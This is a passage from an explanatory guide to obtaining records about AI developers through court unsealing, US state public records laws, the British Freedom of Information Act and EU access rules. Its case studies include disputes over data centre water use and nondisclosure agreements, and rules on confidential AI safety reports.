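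The state secrets privilege lets the government keep evidence out of court if disclosure would endanger national security, even when the defendant is a private company. This can end a case entirely. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit voted six to five to dismiss a suit accusing Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, of helping the CIA fly prisoners to countries where they were tortured. The majority thought any trial would risk exposing secrets. A suit over an AI developer's part in a classified operation could end the same way.

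Many cases settle before trial. The parties then have no reason to file the rest of what they exchanged, and protective orders often require them to return or destroy it.

### How a newspaper can ask for a sealed filing

A news organisation can ask for a document in a court's files without having a legal claim of its own. It can check the docket for sealed entries, then file a motion to intervene in the case for the limited purpose of unsealing them. The party that wants secrecy has to justify it, and the judge can keep the seal, lift it or order a redacted version. The news organisation can usually appeal if it loses.

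How much justification a judge requires to seal a document depends on the court and the document. In the Ninth Circuit, a party needs "compelling reasons" to seal papers that are more than tangentially related to the merits, such as exhibits to a motion for summary judgment. For papers about a side issue, "good cause" is enough. Federal judges in Washington, D.C., instead weigh six factors, including the public's need for the document, whether it has been public before, and how disclosure would harm anyone who objects.

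The rules on public access to court records favour the press more than Exemption 4 does, under which an agency often has to show only some commercial harm. A developer could persuade the Pentagon to black out a contract term and then, in a lawsuit, have to defend the same redaction to a judge under a stricter test. But the right of access normally covers only what someone has filed with the court, not the thousands of other pages the lawyers may hold.

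Unsealing can also take a long time. In a copyright suit that authors brought against Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026) addressed requests to seal papers about class certification, fair use and discovery disputes. The judge had publicly ruled on fair use in June 2025, months before the court decided how much of the evidence to unseal.

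### Discovery inside FOIA suits

People who sue under FOIA seldom get discovery. Most factual disputes are about the agency's search and its reasons for withholding records. Judges presume that the agency is acting in good faith, so they normally accept detailed declarations on these points, together with a Vaughn index. Discovery could also give the requester the information that the agency claims is exempt.

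A judge may make an exception if there is real evidence of bad faith, or if the requester needs facts to show that FOIA applies. The second situation arose with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that President Trump set up in January 2025. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, sued for its records. The government said FOIA didn't cover DOGE because it only advised the president.

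In April 2025 Judge Christopher Cooper ordered DOGE to answer questions, produce documents and make its acting head, Amy Gleason, available to testify. The watchdog suing DOGE wanted to know what it had recommended to agencies and whether they had followed its advice, because a body that directs others looks more like an agency than an adviser.

The Supreme Court found parts of the order too broad in June 2025. The Court said in an unsigned ruling that a body's ability to persuade others doesn't make it an agency, and that courts should show restraint in probing the executive branch's internal communications. It sent the case back for the lower courts to narrow the order, leaving some discovery possible. Three justices would have left the order in place.

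The ruling makes discovery harder to get in disputes over AI, where White House offices are often involved. Protect Democracy, for example, wants to know who classified the White House framework for reviewing models, and when. A judge would probably ask the government for a more detailed declaration before letting anyone question officials. The Intercept has a somewhat better argument for discovery in its suit, because a government lawyer confirmed that a document was OpenAI's final contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Even there, a judge would more likely order a new search and a sworn explanation.

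### Who chooses the questions

Anthropic's suits show that a motivated litigant can bring out documents that a requester can't. The company already had half the correspondence, so the government could not determine the whole account by choosing what went into its file. Anthropic submitted 27 exhibits and statements from five company officials on the day it sued, whereas the public waited almost fourteen months for the original text of the 2025 contracts. Under FOIA, the department would very likely have withheld at least part of Michael's memo as internal advice. In court it had to produce the memo because it had no other written justification.

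But Anthropic and the government asked only what they needed to win. Neither had much reason to explore how the military used Claude in combat, what the department paid for it, or whether other developers had accepted the terms that Anthropic refused. Judges can add their own questions, but they also keep to what the case requires. Judge Lin posted five questions for the lawyers before the summary judgment hearing in July, according to Lawfare.

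A court file can help outsiders write better requests by giving them names, dates and descriptions of specific documents. The law required the department to consider less drastic measures than exclusion before designating Anthropic, but Lin found no discussion of such measures in the record. A reporter could request every document from the department that discusses them, and even a reply that it found none would be worth publishing.

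## State and local records in the United States

Each state has its own public records law for the city councils, water utilities and county boards that AI developers deal with when they build data centres. FOIA does not cover these bodies. The state laws share FOIA's basic design, but their details vary a good deal.

### How state laws differ from FOIA

| State | Who may ask | Time limit | First place to challenge a local refusal |
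|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon | Anyone | Five working days to acknowledge, normally ten more to answer | The county's district attorney |
| Virginia | Virginia citizens, and news media that serve the state | Five working days, plus seven if needed | A local court |
| Tennessee | Tennessee citizens | Seven working days to release, refuse or give a date | A local court |
| Ohio | Anyone | A "reasonable" time | A local court, or the state Court of Claims |

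Anyone in the world can use the federal FOIA, but the Supreme Court held in 2013 that Virginia could limit its public records law to its own citizens. A New York newsroom that wants a Tennessee utility's contract with an AI developer may therefore need a Tennessee resident to sign the request.

State laws sometimes apply to private organisations that do public work. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported that a Georgia judge ordered the Atlanta Police Foundation, a nonprofit, to release records about a police training centre it had built on city land. Tennessee's courts ask whether a private body is the "functional equivalent" of a government agency. This could matter for data centres, because cities often have a chamber of commerce or development partnership recruit companies. Most chambers would probably not meet this test, since they have many private members and do other work.

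State exemptions for company secrets are often narrower than FOIA's Exemption 4. Many states protect only trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because competitors don't have it and that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. Ohio's courts weigh six factors, including how much the information cost to develop and how hard it would be for others to duplicate. Oregon's records law adds a public interest test, so an agency may have to release even a trade secret. But the law firm Crowell & Moring notes that Oregon agencies can also cite a separate trade secrets statute that has no such test.

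A promise of confidentiality generally can't create an exemption that the legislature didn't write. Otherwise any official could opt out of the records law by signing a contract. Some exemptions do partly depend on a promise. Virginia, for example, exempts information that a business voluntarily provides for economic development after a public body promises to keep it confidential, but only if the information is proprietary.

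### Tests of requests about algorithms

*Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (Brauneis and Goodman 2018) is the best-known test of how these laws work for government software. The two law professors sent 42 requests to agencies in 23 states about six programs, which predicted where crime would occur, scored defendants awaiting trial, flagged children at risk of abuse and rated teachers. They asked for enough information to judge what policy choices each program contained and how well it worked.

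Almost no agency released both its model and a substantial account of how it was built. The main exception was Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which released both for its child welfare model. Some courts replied that records laws didn't apply to them, and other bodies cited trade secrets or agreements with the supplier. But Brauneis and Goodman concluded that a lack of records was a bigger obstacle than trade secrecy. Agencies often had little to release because nobody had written down what the program was for or the supplier had never explained how it had developed the program.

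Nobody appears to have repeated the test on a similar scale, so it is hard to say whether agencies have improved. Two newer studies cover related questions. *Is It Just Dumb Luck?* (Sanders, Stewart and Molchanov, 2024) examined records laws and court cases on licence plate readers, gunshot detectors and similar city technology. It found that officials regularly rely on exemptions, often those for law enforcement, even in states that define "public record" broadly. Selin and Butcher (2024) sent the same request, which was not about algorithms, to 248 state agencies. The strictness of a state's law only partly explained what the agencies provided, and their leadership, function and policy mission also mattered.

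If anything, I expect a request about a general-purpose language model to be less successful than the 2018 requests. Some of those programs were scoring formulas simple enough for an agency to print on a page. A city that subscribes to a chatbot has no such formula, and its supplier is unlikely to have explained how the model was trained. The city should at least have the contract, its own instructions to the model and any tests its staff ran.

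### Google's water in The Dalles

Google opened one of its first data centres in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, about twenty years ago. In September 2021 Mike Rogoway, a reporter for The Oregonian, asked the city about a new water agreement with Google but forgot to ask how much water the company already used. He then emailed the question, and the city treated it as a public records request and refused it, as he described in Columbia Journalism Review's *'The Largest Hay Shed in Oregon'?* (2026).

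The city argued that the figure was a trade secret and that releasing it would harm Google's competitive position. Rogoway appealed to the district attorney. He pointed out that Google's water use in South Carolina was already public and that none of the three nondisclosure agreements the newspaper had obtained mentioned water, according to Columbia Gorge News. Eight days later the district attorney ruled that the city had not proved its claim and ordered it to release the records.

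The city sued the reporter and his newspaper instead. This differs from a federal reverse FOIA suit, in which a company sues the agency. Google had agreed to pay the city's legal bills, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Google uses a lot of water in Oregon's city of The Dalles*. The mayor said the company was worried about competitors learning how it cooled its servers.

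Google later changed its mind, and the two sides settled in December 2022. The agreement, attached to Wasco County Circuit Court's *Stipulated General Judgment of Dismissal* (2022), required the city to release annual totals for 2012 to 2021, provide later years on request and pay $53,173 in legal fees. The city admitted nothing and kept the right to claim trade secrecy for other records, such as readings from individual meters. The agreement refers to Google only as "Design LLC, an industrial water user". Design LLC is the name on the accounts, so a requester who searched local records for "Google" could easily miss them.

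WaterWatch's *Google's Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show* reproduces the newspaper's findings that Google used about 355 million gallons in 2021, 29% of the city's water, and that its use had tripled since 2017. *The Dalles' mayor called OPB's data center story inaccurate* (Ehrlich, 2026) reports that a later request by Oregon Public Broadcasting yielded a figure of 434.4 million gallons for 2024. The broadcaster used these numbers in its coverage of the city's attempt to acquire 150 acres of national forest and triple the size of its reservoir. City officials and Google deny that the expansion is for Google.

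No judge decided whether water use is a trade secret in Oregon, so the case set no precedent. But it led Google to say it would stop treating water use at individual sites as a trade secret anywhere in the country. Rogoway said in July 2026 that the city was still withholding Google's forecasts of its future water use.

### The nondisclosure agreement in Botetourt County

The next dispute, in Virginia, concerned Google's forecasts. In June 2025 officials in Botetourt County announced that the company had bought 312 acres for a possible data centre. The Western Virginia Water Authority then signed contracts to supply the site. When The Roanoke Rambler, a local news site, asked for the contracts, the authority blacked out the amount of water, saying that the figure was proprietary and that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement. In WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure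 agreements* (2026), the authority's director said such agreements had previously ended once a company announced its project, but this one had continued.

The Rambler's founder, Henri Gendreau, paid $86 to file a suit and argued it himself in a hearing of about an hour. A Google director said in a sworn statement that rivals could use the figures to infer the project's size and design. Gendreau answered that Google already publishes water use for its data centres around the world. *Google Strives To Keep Data Center Water Use Secret*, his account in The Roanoke Rambler, quotes the November 2025 ruling. Judge Leisa Ciaffone held that the estimate was not proprietary in the plain meaning of the word, because Google did not own, make or sell it.

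The nondisclosure agreement therefore did not affect the result. Google would have had a stronger case under Exemption 4, where such an agreement can help show that information is confidential.

The authority offered to report actual water use once Google became a customer, as state law requires. Ciaffone thought this was inadequate, writing that information provided "when the ink is dry on the deal is useless". I find this the most persuasive part of the ruling. Residents can use actual figures to check whether a company has kept within its limits, but they need a forecast to decide whether to object to the project.

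The state appeals court twice declined to pause the order, and Gendreau's lawyers asked the judge to hold the authority's director in contempt. The authority released the contracts in February 2026. The Roanoke Rambler's *Water Authority Releases Google Data Center Records Ahead of Scheduled Contempt Hearing* reports that the contracts promise Google 2 million gallons a day by January 2028, and that Google may later ask for up to 8 million. The authority's largest existing customer, a Coca-Cola bottling plant, uses about 260,000 gallons a day. The numbers were expected because a draft had leaked the previous July. The ruling may matter more than the numbers, but it comes from one trial judge, and the appeals court's refusal to pause it did not decide whether it was correct.

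A second lawsuit had a larger effect. Virginia's Freedom of Information Act covers public meetings as well as records, whereas the federal government has a separate law for meetings. Dickens's *Judge halts Google data center construction in Botetourt County, orders public hearing* (2026) reports that a resident sued the county's board of supervisors, its economic development authority and Google's property developer. On 24 June 2025 the board had met in private for more than an hour, then immediately taken up a resolution that wasn't on the agenda, concerning the data centre's performance agreement. On 23 November 2026 Judge Michael Doucette found that the board had already agreed to it in private. All Virginia News' *Botetourt board closed session on Greenfield land, secret businesses before deal vote* (2026) reports that he declared the board's actions on the data centre that day void.

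The ruling stopped construction on a $3 billion campus until the county holds a proper public hearing, after which the board can approve the same agreement again. Under FOIA, by contrast, the deal stands even if the requester wins. Megan Rhyne, who runs the Virginia Coalition for Open Government, said in the group's *Transparency News, 11/24/26* (2026) that even in Virginia, judges seldom invalidate a decision over a breach of the act.

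### A site plan in Ohio and turbines in Memphis

A developer's claim to secrecy is stronger for site plans, as an Ohio case shows. In late 2025 Kristin Allen began asking the city of Sidney for its agreements with Amazon over a 240-acre data centre site. The city took 14 to 18 weeks to provide two contracts, a water and sewer services contract with no redactions and another with limited redactions. It withheld a 127-page site plan, and Amazon joined the case to defend that decision.

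In *Allen v. Sidney* (2026), a special master at the Ohio Court of Claims, who makes recommendations to the judge, rejected the argument that a draft can't be a public record. But she found that the plan, which showed the buildings, utilities and security fence, was a trade secret. Amazon let people see it only if they needed to and had signed nondisclosure agreements. She called part of Amazon's evidence of competitive harm "arguably conclusory", but accepted that a rival could use the plan. She also recommended that the city pay the costs of the case because it had taken too long over the two contracts.

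The nondisclosure agreements helped Amazon in this case because they were evidence that it had guarded the plan. They didn't stop the release of the water contract, the kind of document that Google and the Virginia authority had fought to redact.

Aerial photographs, not a records request, showed outsiders how many gas turbines the AI developer xAI had at its site in Memphis, Tennessee. The company announced in June 2024 that it would build a supercomputer in a former appliance factory there, and city council members complained that nobody had told them beforehand. In January 2025 xAI applied to the county health department for a permit to run 15 turbines. That spring the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, photographed the site from the air and counted 35. Its thermal images suggested that 33 were running, although the mayor had said only 15 were.

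The company said that temporary turbines didn't need a permit in their first year. If so, it had no reason to apply for permits for the others, and a requester who asked the health department for the permit file would have found only the 15 turbines that the county approved in July 2025. A records request can reach only what a company has told the government or what officials have found out for themselves. In this case, observers in a hired aircraft found the other turbines before either had happened.

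### How common the agreements are

In 2025, Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington, and a colleague surveyed 31 Virginia data centre projects and found nondisclosure agreements in at least 25. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) cites that survey and reports that records requests in Louisiana turned up at least 54 agreements signed by elected officials since early 2024, for data centres and other projects. The signers for one $3.6 billion campus included at least five state senators and every member of the board that negotiated the deal.

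Requesters can often get the non-disclosure agreements themselves, though sometimes only after suing or threatening to sue. Inside Climate News' *Alabama Data Center Non-Disclosure Agreement Required City Officials to Destroy Records* reports that the city of Bessemer released its agreement after environmental groups threatened to sue. Baton Rouge Business Report's *A court fight over Ascension NDAs tests Louisiana's public records law* reports that, in a case about an industrial park, a judge ordered Ascension Parish to release its agreements because it had not followed the steps that state law requires before claiming confidentiality. A parish that had followed those steps might have been allowed to withhold its agreements.

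Officials say that companies won't negotiate without these agreements. Susan Bourgeois, Louisiana's economic development secretary, argues that they let the state bring more people into confidential talks. Wes Cummins, whose company Applied Digital is building the $3.6 billion campus, says that because its shares trade publicly, an official who knows about an unannounced site could break insider trading rules without realising it. He also admitted that the agreements feel "sneaky to people".

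The insider trading argument is reasonable, but it justifies secrecy only until the company announces the project, and the Virginia authority kept Google's water figures secret for months afterwards. Another Louisiana parish, West Feliciana, secured a $10 billion data centre without a nondisclosure agreement and posted the signed deal, the land appraisals and the water and power terms online. Other companies might not accept this much disclosure, but the deal shows that investment doesn't always depend on secrecy.

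Some governments are now restricting the practice. In August 2026, Pennsylvania's governor barred state agencies under his control from signing such agreements for data centres, and legislators in Michigan, Oklahoma, Kentucky and Ohio have introduced bills to ban them. Microsoft has said it will stop using them with local governments. But a ban doesn't guarantee openness. Port Washington, Wisconsin, signed no agreement but was still sued for releasing emails about a data centre without their attachments, according to Milwaukee Neighborhood News Service.

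### Safety reports under state AI laws

California and New York have passed laws that require frontier developers to send safety information to a state office, but both laws exempt the most sensitive reports from public records requests.

California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the largest must also send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. According to CalMatters, the law exempts three kinds of document from the California Public Records Act: the incident reports, the internal-use assessments and certain reports by developers' employees. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to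 *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or sooner if lives are at risk | 72 hours |
| Exempt from records requests | Incident reports, internal-use risk assessments, employee reports | Incident reports, internal-use risk assessments |
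| Official public summary | Yearly from January 2027 | Yearly from January 2028 |

The summaries will contain much less than the reports. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reproduces the requirement for "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents the office has reviewed, and California's wording is almost the same. Readers might learn that developers reported six incidents in a year, but not which models were involved. Both laws also require developers to write and publish their own safety plans and reports on new models.

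Legislators had good reasons for some of this secrecy. An incident report may describe a weakness that the developer hasn't yet fixed, and an employee who reports an employer needs protection. Reporting is compulsory, but a company decides how much detail to include and, in doubtful cases, whether an event counts as an incident. A developer that expected its report to become public would probably include less detail. Without these laws the state might not have the reports at all, so the public hasn't lost any access it had before.

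The main objection to the exemptions is that they cover whole categories of documents and never expire. California's ordinary records law already lets an agency withhold a document if the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the interest in disclosure. SB 53 requires no such weighing, so a report on a flaw that the developer fixed three years earlier is as secret as one on a flaw that hackers could use today. Outsiders also can't check whether the state responded sensibly to a serious report. By contrast, California's motor vehicle department posts each self-driving car collision report online under the company's name. A crash report is less likely to teach anyone how to cause harm, but the comparison suggests that the state could at least name the AI developer once the danger has passed.

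The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California officials may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. A copy that reaches a federal agency could become an agency record under FOIA, and California's exemption would not by itself allow the agency to withhold it. The agency would very likely cite Exemption 4, but it would then normally have to show foreseeable harm, which California officials do not have to do.

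A requester in either state can still ask for records not named in the exemptions, such as those showing how many reports the office has received, its instructions to staff, and its emails with developers about overdue reports. Officials might find other grounds for withholding some of these, but they would have difficulty justifying secrecy about the number of reports. In California, that number could be available before the first official summary.

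## Requests in the United Kingdom and the European Union

When a company's prices fall under a business exemption in the United Kingdom, officials must also ask whether the public interest in disclosure outweighs the reasons for withholding them. The European Union has a weaker form of this test. In the United States, an agency may withhold prices that meet the conditions of FOIA's business exemption, even if the requester shows that the public badly needs to know them.

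### The British act and its public interest test

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 lets anyone in the world ask a British public authority for information it holds. Most requests are free, and the authority normally has 20 working days to answer, as under the US law. The act covers ministers' departments and the prime minister's office, so it has no gap like the one around the US president's advisers. A requester who is refused can ask for an internal review, then complain for free to the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and then appeal to a tribunal.

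Section 43 of the act exempts trade secrets and any other information whose disclosure "would, or would be likely to, prejudice the commercial interests of any person". "Any person" includes the authority itself, so a department can protect its own bargaining position, which FOIA's business exemption doesn't allow. But section 43 is a "qualified" exemption, which means that even when it applies, the authority must release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. A few other exemptions are "absolute" and don't require this weighing.

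The authority that receives a request makes the first decision on whether the public interest favours disclosure. In April 2025 someone asked the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then responsible for AI policy, for papers on meetings between its secretary of state, Peter Kyle, and companies including Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. DSIT's *Response* (2025) lists eight briefings and meeting notes and explains why the department withheld parts of them. It cited four qualified exemptions, for national security, international relations, policy-making and commercial interests, and decided that the public interest favoured withholding the material under each. Its arguments, which would apply to almost any meeting with any company, were that ministers and companies needed a "safe space" to discuss AI policy and that companies might otherwise stop confiding in officials.

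The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has sometimes upheld refusals. A requester who wanted papers on ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment lost twice. The ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025) upheld the use of section 43 and of section 36, which protects the effective conduct of public affairs. The ICO's *HM Treasury* (2026) let the Treasury withhold its papers on the same investment because they concerned policy-making, but the Treasury had released more information at internal review and again during the ICO's investigation.

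The test gives requesters an argument that FOIA lacks, but these cases include no example of it forcing the release of an AI company's commercial information. Two requesters won rulings against the work and tax departments in 2025, but those rulings concerned other exemptions.

### A minister's chatbot queries

In January 2025 a requester asked DSIT for Kyle's whole ChatGPT history, after he said publicly that he used the chatbot in his job. Three more requests followed within three months.

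| What the requester asked for | Month in 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A full export of Kyle's ChatGPT history | January | Refused on cost |
| A plain text copy of his official prompts and the replies | February | Released |
| The official AI prompts and replies of four other ministers | March | Refused as too burdensome |
| Records of all UK ministers' chatbot use | April | Refused |

The first refusal relied on a cost limit that has no close equivalent in FOIA. A central government department may refuse a request if finding and extracting the information would cost more than £600, which the rules equate to 24 hours of work. Kyle had used one account for personal and official questions, and DSIT's *Response* (2025) explains that only the official ones counted as information the department held. Staff would have had to convert a data file into readable text and then separate the official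 questions from the personal ones. But the department said it could provide a plain text copy of the official exchanges within the limit. The requester asked for that copy the same day, and DSIT's *FOI2025-00120* (2025) records its release four weeks later.

The exchanges were fairly mild. City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts* reports that New Scientist, the magazine that made the request, found Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. He also asked for definitions of "quantum" and "digital inclusion". The release matters mainly because DSIT treated a conversation stored by OpenAI as government information. In the United States, a requester may have to prove that an agency controls such a conversation before FOIA applies.

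The March request used much the same wording as the earlier one, but it asked about Feryal Clark, Lord Vallance, Chris Bryant and Baroness Jones and covered every generative AI system. DSIT's *Response* (2025) refused it under section 14, which is mainly for vexatious requests but also covers those that would place a "grossly oppressive burden" on an authority. The department said it had found a large volume of material with sensitive passages scattered through it, and suggested asking instead about, for example, an email with a particular subject line. That advice suggests the department may have searched mailboxes rather than exported four chat histories.

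A department would now find it harder to search that way. The ICO's *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence*, guidance issued in 2026, tells authorities that prompts written for work and the answers to them are subject to the act. If a tool keeps past conversations and a request covers them, the authority must search the tool. The cost and burden limits still apply, so a requester does best to name one minister, one product and a short period.

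### The memoranda with AI developers

The British government has published its 2025 memoranda of understanding with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The US government has released no text of its testing agreements with the same companies. This difference is weak evidence that Britain is more open, because the British memoranda contain little that either side would want to hide. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) records a "shared intent" to form partnerships that promote economic growth. DSIT's announcement, *OpenAI to expand UK office and work with government departments*, describes the memorandum as voluntary, not legally binding and separate from any decision to buy the company's products.

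A request about such a memorandum is therefore more useful if it covers what happened after the signing. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reports that the consultancy Valliance made such a request, and the department replied that it had "not undertaken any trials" under the OpenAI memorandum. More than seven months had passed since the signing. Valliance advises companies on adopting AI, so it had some interest in showing the government to be slow, but the statement about trials came from the department.

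The reply covers only one department and one memorandum, so it doesn't show whether the government as a whole was using OpenAI's products. Officials were already using an OpenAI model, GPT-4o, in Consult, a tool that sorts the public's responses to government consultations, and another department could buy ChatGPT under an ordinary contract. The same question could be asked about the Anthropic and Google DeepMind memoranda, with a separate request to each department that might have acted on them.

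Requesters now also have to work out which department to ask. The government broke up DSIT in 2026 and divided its work among the Cabinet Office and two other departments, according to DSIT's closing page, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*.

### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the British government, is now part of the Cabinet Office, so requests about it go there. The institute publishes many of its results, but the government is much less open about which models developers let it test, and when.

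In January 2026 a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government gives no "running commentary" on such access because of commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the same question were refused under the act, the requester could appeal to the ICO, which isn't possible with a parliamentary answer.

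The Cabinet Office could cite several exemptions. Section 23 is absolute and covers information that came from or relates to the intelligence agencies, which work with the institute. Section 24 covers national security more widely but is subject to a public interest test. The office could also use section 43 and argue that developers, who take part voluntarily, would stop if it released the information. That argument became more plausible in September 2026, when *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that the two companies would not give the institute access to new models. But the reports also show why the public has an interest in the answer, because people may wrongly assume that the institute examined a model when its developer declined the test. A yes or no for each model would reveal very little about how the model works.

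British authorities, like US agencies, may sometimes refuse even to confirm that they hold information. Thomas Elsbury challenged such a refusal when he wanted to know whether the tax authority's research tax credit team used language models. In his request, which the First-tier Tribunal reproduced in *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025), he asked what the models were for, who supplied them and how the team protected taxpayers' data. The tax authority relied on an exemption for the assessment and collection of tax.

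The tribunal thought the predicted harm speculative and found "considerable force" in Elsbury's arguments, according to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools*. Taxpayers had received letters with American spellings and inconsistent reasoning, and there was evidence that the authority's opaque methods discouraged genuine claims. The tribunal ordered the authority to confirm whether it held the information, and then either release it or cite another exemption. The public interest test did decide this case, but the ruling did not guarantee that Elsbury would get the information. The government would have a stronger security argument against a request for the AI Security Institute's list of models.

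### A research agency outside the act

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds ambitious, risky research, including a £59 million programme on mathematical guarantees for the safety of AI systems. Parliament created the agency in 2022 and left it off the list of bodies that the Freedom of Information Act covers.

Ministers gave two reasons for excluding ARIA from the British Freedom of Information Act. They didn't want requests to take up the time of its small staff, and they wanted programme managers to back projects that would probably fail, without worrying about press coverage of each failure. Critics answered that DARPA, the Pentagon research agency on which ministers had modelled ARIA, is subject to the American FOIA and receives only a few dozen requests a year. That comparison makes the administrative argument hard to sustain, particularly since the British act already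 lets a small body refuse expensive requests. The argument about risk is better, but it supports withholding some records about live projects, not permanently excluding the agency.

ARIA's exclusion from the act does not extend to public bodies that deal with it. British universities are subject to the act, so a requester can ask one for its ARIA grant agreement. A requester can also ask the government department that oversees ARIA for its correspondence with ARIA. If the grant went to a private AI company, neither the company nor ARIA has to answer a request.

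### What the British registers add

Two public registers, Contracts Finder and Find a Tender, list UK government contracts. Much like the US award data, they show the supplier, value and dates. One entry from Contracts Finder (2025) records an £18.1 million contract with Amazon Web Services running from June 2025 to September 2027. Find a Tender lists a £5 million procurement of research support for the AI Security Institute, with a description of what the institute wanted. The Procurement Act 2023 goes further than US law by requiring buyers to publish the text of most new contracts worth more than £5 million, though they may black out commercially sensitive passages. Neither register includes memoranda that commit no money.

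In a third register, kept under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, central government bodies describe algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions or interact directly with the public. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the standard became mandatory in 2025 and that 125 records have been published. US agencies must list a wider range of uses, so a chatbot that helps civil servants draft emails belongs in a US inventory but not necessarily in the British register.

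A public body's plan to publish information later does not always justify refusing a request for it. The Department for Work and Pensions refused to release a list of the AI tools it planned to add to the register, saying it would publish the information later. The ICO (2025) rejected this and ordered the department to disclose the list within 30 days, except for what it had already published.

### The EU's access rules

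Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right to documents held by the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. As under FOIA, the right applies no matter who wrote the document, so it covers a developer's letter to the Commission. The institution has 15 working days to answer and may take another 15. A requester who is refused must ask the institution to reconsider, and can then go to the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

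Two of the exceptions in Article 4 matter most for AI companies. The first applies if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, "unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure". The requester generally has to show that interest, whereas in Britain the authority has to justify secrecy. The EU courts have also been sceptical of general appeals to transparency.

Companies still have to be specific about harm. In 2020 the Court of Justice upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a clinical study report on a muscular dystrophy drug, because its maker, PTC Therapeutics, hadn't shown concretely how release would hurt it. In the Seife case, which involved another company's muscular dystrophy data, a US court also required evidence of commercial harm, but the company had produced it and won.

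The second exception protects decision-making. Before a decision, an institution may withhold a document that it wrote for internal use or received from outside, if disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making. After the decision, the exception covers only opinions for internal use. A company's lobbying paper therefore loses this protection, although the commercial exception may still apply. An overriding public interest can defeat the decision-making exception at either stage.

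### OpenAI's lobbying on the AI Act

The best-known release about an AI developer came while the EU was negotiating the AI Act, its main law on AI. In June 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine on documents the European Commission had released in response to access requests. They included a seven-page paper OpenAI had sent to officials in September 2022.

Lawmakers were then considering whether to treat general-purpose AI systems as "high-risk", a label that brings strict duties on testing, documentation and human oversight. OpenAI argued against this. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," the company wrote. It accepted that customers could put the model to high-risk uses, and wanted the duties to fall mainly on those uses. The paper became public about nine months after OpenAI sent it. The European Parliament had voted on its version of the law days earlier, but the final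 negotiations were still to come.

The European Parliament's version of the AI Act didn't treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. OpenAI had asked for this, but Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing, and the documents can't show whose arguments, if any, were persuasive. Sam Altman was publicly calling for AI regulation in spring 2023, but the documents show that OpenAI had privately asked officials to narrow a particular rule. These positions are compatible, since a company can favour regulation and still object to a draft. US lobbying reports would not have revealed the difference, only that OpenAI had lobbied on AI.

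The next big negotiation was over the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign it to show how they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it using comments from about a thousand participants, and model developers also had separate workshops with the drafters. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups critical of corporate lobbying, argued in April 2025 that this gave the developers privileged access. They relied on interviews and lobbying papers, so their account doesn't show how the Commission handles access requests about the code.

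A request for developers' comments on the drafts should be stronger now than it was during the drafting, because the decision-making exception no longer protects papers from outside. A company's opinion about a rule is seldom a commercial secret, though a comment explaining how the company tests an unreleased model might be.

### The AI Act's confidentiality rule

Under the AI Act, the Commission's AI Office gets far more information about frontier models than it would through lobbying. Developers must keep technical documentation and provide it when the office asks. Those with the most capable models must also report serious incidents. Signatories of the code of practice send the office their safety frameworks and a report on each new model.

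Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, and everyone else who applies the law, to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain in that work. The protected interests include trade secrets, other confidential business information, source code, inspections and national security. The articles on general-purpose models expressly apply this rule to the documentation that developers provide. Officials may also request only data that is strictly necessary, so their files may contain less than an outsider expects.

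Article 78 doesn't clearly override Regulation 1049/2001, and no EU court appears to have ruled on how the two interact. The Commission's most likely argument comes from competition law. The courts allow it to presume, without examining each document, that releasing files from a merger or cartel investigation would do harm, because companies submit those documents under special confidentiality rules. If the courts extended that presumption to the AI Office's files, a requester would have to rebut it or show an overriding public interest. The PTC ruling weighs against extending it, since the Court of Justice refused to presume that clinical reports a drug company had to submit to a regulator were confidential.

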